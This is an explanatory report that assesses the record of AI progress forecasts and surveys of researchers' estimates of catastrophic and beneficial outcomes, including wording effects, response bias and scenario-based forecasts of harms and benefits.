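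Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though this covers only three questions. On weapons, many respondents reasoned that AI would struggle to invent a new threat. But a model could also meet OpenAI's threshold by giving enough help to someone with only basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 gave that much help.

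People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so a single year of scores did little to settle their longer-term disagreement. Some of that disagreement is about how well benchmarks measure how close full automation is. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that full automation is decades away, thinks they measure this poorly.

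### Eighteen months of forecasts, by group

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. According to Todd (2026), superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when an executive promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

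Todd's own forecasts were among those that events overtook, including ones made after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average in every group | 53% by end of 2025 |
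| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LEAP's members had disagreed widely about LiveCodeBench Pro. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on its hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A median doesn't show the views of these forecasters, who may turn out to have been the best on the panel.

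In another LEAP survey, an AI model nearly matched the experts' and superforecasters' year-end forecasts before the survey closed. On April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking panelists how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, and Todd's forecast was six hours. On May 8, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 3.1 hours.

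Todd's scoring is biased toward finding underestimates, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but could not yet have proved too high. Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would have combined annualized revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out to be an overestimate. Still, several of the misses were too large for this bias to explain. FrontierMath scores, for example, had already reached 40% a year before the date for which Todd had forecast 32%.

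*2025 in AI predictions*, by contrast, graded a collection of public statements about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Dario Amodei had expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September, which the grader judged false in any sense that matters. One commentator predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best score at the end of the year was 37.2%.

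These failures are compatible with Todd's findings, because people who make striking public predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect something striking. Surveys also include people who would not have posted a prediction. Someone who follows AI mainly through the boldest claims will repeatedly see progress fall short of them, even though the typical forecaster has been underestimating it.

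### The forecasts for mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In ESPAI's December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

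The experts on LEAP had been more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. A 60% forecast for an event that then happens earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score does not measure the error in timing. A government that planned around a better-than-even chance by 2040 would have been badly unprepared for the event to happen in 2026.

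Some of the late dates reflect strict wording as much as doubts about AI. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, but the question requires AI to find the solution independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish it. Some LEAP panelists pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Wording can't explain the most recent forecasting failure. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

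Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027, and gives two reasons for the mistake. FrontierMath scores rose faster than expected, and Todd had also thought that AI might get very good at hard problems with known answers long before it had new ideas. The second belief was reasonable in 2025, when AI systems won Olympiad gold but all failed the sixth problem, usually one of the hardest. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 in July 2026. The famous open problem was solved two months later.

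A few people did predict that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* correctly marks this as false, but McLau missed the date by less than a year, compared with almost three decades for the median researcher in ESPAI.

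### Where the errors came from

One cause was that experienced forecasters usually expect growth that suddenly speeds up to fall back towards its long-run rate, which is sensible because many apparent accelerations are noise. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. If a time horizon had doubled every seven months in the past and was now doubling every four, it would grow about sixfold over 18 months on the old trend and 23-fold on the new one. A forecaster who assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months would expect about tenfold growth, less than half the growth on the new trend.

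The older pace of progress had also been a decent guide for the 352 researchers who predicted, in an earlier survey in 2016, when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing high school essays and folding laundry. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that, overall, the researchers had got the pace "just right".

Someone with unbiased expectations should find new models disappointing about as often as impressive, so repeated surprises in the same direction should have made forecasters suspect a bias. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two models that performed well above the writer's expectations, then another that exceeded the writer's raised expectations within months. Planned Obsolescence published *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* about a month after its forecasts for 2026, when its software engineering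 forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

A second mistake, which Todd admits, was to think about benchmark scores in percentage points instead of log-odds. On FrontierMath, this correction can help, but the forecast depends more on the starting point than on the choice of curve. The best score was 2% in late 2024, before o3, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending those two points in log-odds gives 96% for the end of 2026, close to what happened. But starting from o3's 24%, which was announced only weeks later and is also defensible, gives 60%.

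Forecasters who know that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve can also overshoot. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified would climb quickly once they reached the steep part of the curve, and forecast a score near the maximum. Progress had slowed by then. Epoch AI could not fully explain the slowdown, since all the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

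Forecasters were also overconfident. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For most quantities, he asked for a 90% confidence interval, a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) could tell that the ranges were too narrow before the results were known. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, for example, the ranges overlapped so little that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them, when the correct answer should have fallen inside about 90%.

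Carlini saw similar overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who dismissed it as a fad. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, a range that captures the truth half the time needs to be about 2.4 times as wide to capture it 90% of the time. His readers are not a representative sample, and people without training often give narrow ranges on any subject. Some readers were out of date. Their highest guess for how well AI would do in the programming contest was below the median contestant, a level Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 had probably already passed.

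### What forecasters got right

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026. They deserve some credit for not assuming that impressive models would quickly transform the economy. But this was easier to predict than benchmark scores. The XPT's no-change rule would have given the same forecast, and so would most people on either side of the debate about AI, including those who expect an economic upheaval in the 2030s.

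The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that AI models become impressive at the pace optimists predict, but useful at the slower pace sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this, except that revenue grew faster than either side expected. People also used AI for a larger share of work tasks than most forecasters had predicted, though the effects on jobs and output are still small.

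### What the record says about harm and benefit

One aim of the XPT was to find out whether more accurate forecasters had systematically different views about danger, which would give others a good reason to adopt those views. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

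That result doesn't show that everyone's estimates of long-run risk are equally good. The 38 questions covered weapons and energy as well as AI, and the AI questions were about what systems could do, so a participant could score well overall while misunderstanding AI. A new set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

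Todd's evidence is more directly about the pace of AI progress than about its consequences. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI capabilities have reason to think rapid progress is more likely, along with any harms or benefits they expect it to bring. But that record is not a reason to change their view of how dangerous or beneficial rapid progress would be.

Few forecasts of harm have been tested. In early 2025, the policy researcher Miles Brundage thought that AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would probably appear that year, and *2025 in AI predictions* graded this as probably false. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about which broader views of the risk are right. Someone who gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2040, mostly in the 2030s, expected humanity to survive 2026 almost as confidently as someone who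 gives 0.1%.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI is now close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about economic statistics, conflicts and other events whose outcomes are still unknown. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from theirs by July 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024 and come from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. A live contest on Metaculus avoids the problem of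 old scores. In summer 2026 it was nearly a tie, with ten professionals beating a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

This does little to settle forecasts of transformative AI. Like those of superforecasters, these systems' records come from short-term questions, not unprecedented events. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and experts believe they still trail top superforecasters on such questions. The systems have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two of them about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic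 checks on data centres. One put the chance at 1% and the other at 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was probably too unlike those on which the systems had done well, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time he disliked it.

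## What chance do AI researchers give to very good and very bad outcomes?

Nobody can yet check a prediction about whether advanced AI will be good for humanity, so most of the evidence on that question is opinion. The main survey of AI researchers' opinions is ESPAI. Grace and colleagues report that in October 2023, 68% of its respondents thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was more likely to turn out well than badly. Yet between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

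The 2023 answers are now three years old. Respondents had seen ChatGPT, but not AI that could do a week's worth of programming or solve a famous open problem. AI Impacts also ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022 and late 2024. The mathematics forecast that proved almost three decades too late comes from the 2024 survey.

### Whom AI Impacts asks

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part and sent many reminders, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and had 738 respondents. Researchers from the venues added in 2023 held similar opinions to the rest.

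AI Impacts assigns most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of the sample, so each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. An average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, although some critics took the small numbers of responses to certain questions as a sign that people had refused to answer.

Everyone who finished the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. In one, they divided 100% probability among five long-run results of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". In the other, they directly estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

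The choice of whom to invite can matter as much as the question. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, put a similar five-way question to four groups. These are the average answers:

| Outcome | Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | Conferences on AGI | Greek AI association | 100 most-cited AI authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 17% | 28% | 31% | 20% |
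| On balance good | 24% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% |

People at the AGI conferences gave three times as much probability to "extremely bad" as the most-cited authors did, but they also gave more to "extremely good". They put a total of 52% on the two extremes, against 28% for the most-cited authors, probably because people who attend a conference on AGI already think AGI will have huge effects. ESPAI reduces this selection bias by inviting every author at general AI venues.

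### Optimists who fear catastrophe

In the first ESPAI, in 2016, the median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome, 25% to one that was good on balance, 10% to one that was bad on balance, and 5% to an extremely bad one. (Medians for separate outcomes need not add up to 100%.) The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2022 and 2023, but individual answers varied widely. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while 48% gave it at least 10%, according to *2022 ai expert survey results* (2022).

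Many optimists and pessimists gave some chance to the opposite extreme. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Imagine two respondents who fill in the five boxes, from best to worst, like this:

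| | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 35% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 15% | 20% | 40% | 15% |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by only five points on the chance of something like extinction. They disagree mostly about how good or bad an ordinary, survivable future would be. Someone who knew only those two labels would probably guess wrong about how they would vote on spending more to prevent a catastrophe. The 2023 respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. More than half also thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about harms short of extinction, including misinformation, worsening inequality and stronger authoritarian control.

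Answers vary even more when researchers are asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers given in 2023 to the most general version of this question. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have the same median and mean as Kauk's 1,321 respondents. The median, which news reports nearly always quote, describes a typical researcher. The mean is the probability you get by giving every researcher's opinion equal weight, and a policymaker who can't tell which researchers are right has some reason to prefer it.

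### How wording changes the estimate

AI Impacts asks the direct question in three versions, each to a different random group:

| Version in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be a more likely cause than all of them together. But the median estimate for extinction from loss of control was twice as high as the one for extinction from AI advances in general. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine, as it did for the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland. The doubling may exaggerate the difference in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If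 many respondents choose between 5% and 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

Adding a 100-year limit did not change the median. Respondents may think that any such disaster would happen this century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

It is also unclear what disaster the respondents had in mind. Some mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments, and AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. A permanent dictatorship run with AI might also count as disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* summarizes the headlines of January 2024 as researchers giving a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which is more specific than the answers were.

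Questions about the speed of progress have similar problems. In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" were decades apart. Grace and colleagues also asked about an "intelligence explosion" in several ways. One question described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median respondent gave the argument an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median chance given to a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress within two years of HLMI was 20%, and the median for AI vastly better than humans at every profession within the same two years was 10%. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the periods and events differ, but respondents seem readier to accept an argument for rapid change than to forecast it.

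The largest wording effect comes from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023. One group of respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who got the usual question, a reduction that would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

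ESPAI's 5% would mean very little if the same thing happened with AI researchers, but AI Impacts doubts that it did. A person who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it seems unlikely that all of them meant a tiny chance. AI Impacts also knows of only one experiment that found the effect.

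This is a good reply to the objection that people round up. It is a weaker reply to the possibility that people have no settled number and take one from whatever scale they see. A percentage scale suggests numbers between 1 and 100, while an example about lightning suggests something very rare, so either format could mislead them. AI researchers use probabilities in their work and may be harder to sway, but someone would have to repeat the experiment on them to find out.

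### Do worried researchers respond more often?

About 85% of the people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take the survey. Scientific American suggested that the results might be skewed towards alarm. A reader replying to Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued more specifically that many AI researchers don't worry much about the technology's risks and may have been less inclined to open the survey.

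Even a moderate response bias could distort the median. Suppose only 30% of the researchers contacted would give a risk of 5% or more. If about 25% of them replied, compared with about 11% of everyone else, they would make up half of the respondents. The overall response rate would still be 15%, and the median would still be 5%.

AI Impacts' main defence is that most people could not have known the survey asked about risk when they decided whether to take it, because the invitation did not mention it. Of those who opened the survey and looked at the questions, only about 15% left without answering any. Those who left could have seen at most three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who started answering, 95% reached the end. Even if the people who dropped out were exactly the least worried respondents, the true median would be the answer now at about the 47.5th percentile,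 which is also 5%.

A better test is to look at respondents with no strong interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median estimate of the risk was again 5%, so that figure can't come from campaigners and safety specialists.

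Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their underrepresentation would raise the overall estimate. Both differences in response rate are smaller than the 2.3-fold gap in the example above. An undetected gap of that size is possible, but it is hard to see what would cause it among people who had not been told the topic.

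Large surveys can also have this kind of bias. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, but according to AI Impacts, it had a response rate of 4% and excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge, because it runs a rival survey. The response rate for its own survey is also below the 26% median that one analysis found across 199 surveys, though the same analysis predicts only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

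### Little thought and no special skill

The evidence against self-selection bias in ESPAI also strengthens another objection. If respondents who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, their 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

AI Impacts reports that researchers who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities of very bad outcomes. So there is no sign that further thought reduces concern. But this isn't evidence that further thought makes people more accurate, since people who are alarmed by the danger will probably spend more time thinking about it.

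Researchers also have no proven skill at this kind of forecast. Grace and her colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting or in how societies respond to new technology. The spread of answers is another reason for doubt, because when some experts say 0% and others say 70%, most of them must be far from whatever estimate the evidence best supports.

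AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking them anyway. First, people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whichever adviser is available. AI Impacts asks readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates that need closer study.

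ESPAI seems to be strong evidence that concern about catastrophe is common among ordinary AI researchers, including those who expect AI to do more good than harm. It is weak evidence about whether the risk is nearer 1% or 20%. A critic who thinks the risk is tiny has to explain why so many specialists are wrong, but doesn't have to account for the specific figure of 5%.

### What other groups think

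More recent surveys have mostly asked people what they want to happen, not what they expect. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Grace and colleagues found that respondents to the 2023 ESPAI disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Opinion may well have shifted after the rapid progress of 2026, but these surveys can't establish that because they asked different people different questions.

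Support for a slowdown also can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% might support one because extinction would be so bad. Another who puts it at 20% might oppose one for fear that less careful developers would take the lead.

The same difficulty affects a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners, including former senior officials and retired generals and admirals. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed them about AI in military, cyber and intelligence work and in relation to weapons of mass destruction. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. That majority would include someone who estimated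 the risk at 1% and would tolerate 1%, as well as someone who estimated 30% and would tolerate 10%. The Future of Life Institute, which organized an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the survey.

Surveys of AI safety leaders have the opposite weakness to ESPAI. Their respondents know the arguments well, but most chose their careers because they took the danger seriously. One such survey, in February 2026, drew on people prominent in AI safety and the study of existential risk, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers shared. Their answers show what specialists in AI risk believe and how much they disagree, but they don't represent AI researchers generally. The same was true of the answers from AGI conference attendees in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

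Kauk put ESPAI's general question, word for word, to 241 AI language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. When Kauk asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and newer models' estimates were closer together.

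The models learn from much of the same text, including reports of surveys such as ESPAI, so their agreement doesn't show that their answer is right. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Counting them as 241 extra opinions would count some of the human opinions twice. Someone who asks several chatbots about the risk and gets "about 10%" each time could easily conclude, wrongly, that researchers agree on that figure.

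### Personal estimates and signed statements

Individual researchers' estimates received more attention in 2026 than any survey. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm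 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

These statements don't come from a random sample of researchers, and journalists have little reason to report on a researcher who thinks the risk is 0.1%. The statements are still informative, because people inside the leading companies may have seen evidence that outsiders have not. But those people also work among colleagues who expect AI to transform the world, so their views are not independent of one another.

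The estimates also differ in their time limits and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), a sceptical essay by a Princeton mathematician, includes several in its notes. One is about 50% with no time limit, and another is 70% within three years if AI remains unregulated. A person could hold both views if they thought regulation likely and effective. Klainerman considers it irresponsible to predict confidently that AI will soon kill everyone, and doubts that AI can keep improving itself without human ideas.

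Signed statements have a similar limitation. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. That is enough people to show that the concern extends well beyond a few dissidents. But the count can't be used to estimate what share of employees agree, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the text. The signatories also didn't have to agree on how likely a disaster is.

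Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, so it isn't directly comparable to the answers in the 2023 ESPAI. More than a third of the researchers surveyed put the risk at 10% or more, but they were estimating it over a century or with no time limit.

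## How much better or worse do forecasters expect life to be if AI advances rapidly?

ESPAI asked researchers how advanced AI would turn out, but not how much their answers depended on the pace of progress. Between May and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP members to forecast harms and benefits under both slow and rapid AI progress. Compared with slow progress, the median expert expected rapid progress to bring longer lives and faster growth in rich countries, along with five times the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

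### The panel and its three scenarios

LEAP began surveying its members monthly in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, lists 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. LEAP also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel is not a representative sample of AI researchers, which ESPAI's sample is designed to be. LEAP's main advantage is that the same people answer repeatedly and explain their reasoning. The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* reports that only 7.8% of the comparisons between them showed a statistically significant difference, close to what chance would produce.

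LEAP's scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's salary. The full descriptions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cover much more than software:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve existing technologies | Finishes years of research in months, weeks or days |
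| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints | Could replace nearly the whole team | Better than any human |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load one in any American home as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
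| Self-driving cars | Still limited to certain places or conditions | Go anywhere a human driver can | Go off-road too, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

AI progress may match one scenario in some areas and a different scenario in others. By autumn 2026, AI had solved a Millennium problem and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the slow scenario's description of research. But success in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in household robots, and respondents had to judge which scenario would match best overall.

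### How important will AI be by 2040?

LEAP participants also assess AI's overall importance using the *Technological Richter Scale* from the forecaster Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each step up represents a much larger impact than the last.

| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
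| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | An event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

In summer 2025, experts gave AI an average chance of 63% of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040 (level 8 or higher), and 32% of being transformative by then (level 9 or 10). When the Forecasting Research Institute asked again in spring 2026, the first average had risen to 70%, but the second only to 35%.

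Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Superforecasters most often considered level 7, the same level as credit cards, the most likely in 2025, and level 8 in 2026. Although the averages rose, 11% of participants lowered their forecast by more than one level, while 15% raised theirs by more than one level.

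No one will score these forecasts, because the levels are a matter of opinion. The scale also measures the size of AI's impact without separating good effects from bad ones, so an AI that ended disease and one that ended humanity could both be at level 10. When the institute asked separately about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected it to be positive.

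### Harms and benefits under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the forecasts of harm, which come from a survey in May and June 2026. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the forecasts of benefits, which come from the next survey, in June and July. The table gives the median expert's answers, with a dash where the institute's summaries give a figure only for rapid progress. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die within it.

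| Outcome | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | | 0.08% | 1% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that at least four of the ten largest economies are authoritarian by 2040 | Two are now | – | About 25% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $21 billion (2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
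| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |
| Annual growth in advanced economies, 2050 | About 2% | – | 5% |
| Annual growth in emerging and developing economies, 2050 | 4.4% (2025) | – | About 6% |
| Global life satisfaction (0 to 10), 2040 | 5.44 (2025) | About 5.5 | About 5.5 |

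Experts also saw some chance of more extreme outcomes. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050, and the same chance that emerging and developing economies would be growing by at least 11%. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Among the harms, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that cybercrime losses would reach $93 billion by 2031, and a one-in-twenty chance that five or more of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040.

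Rapid progress therefore raises both the expected benefits and the expected harms. Forecasters on both sides of the argument about risk agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. The same capabilities can help patients and criminals. Experts and superforecasters were more likely than the public to expect AI's overall effect to be positive, but they also gave a much higher chance of a serious accident or attack. Experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event before the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

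Even a small increase in the risk of catastrophe means many expected deaths. Forecasters put the risk by 2050 four percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. With a world population of eight billion, a catastrophe that just met the definition, killing a tenth of humanity, would kill 800 million people, so four points amount to 32 million expected deaths. At the 2050 rate, rapid progress would take about 28 years to save that many lives from the three diseases. This comparison leaves out every other benefit, including the extra decade of life expectancy, and the possibility that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity.

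The benefits and the catastrophes would also mostly occur in different futures. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves life expectancy at 60, and otherwise expects it to be about 95. The median is still about 95, though the mean is 91.5. The table's figures for health and growth describe a future near the middle of the range and barely reflect the worst ones.

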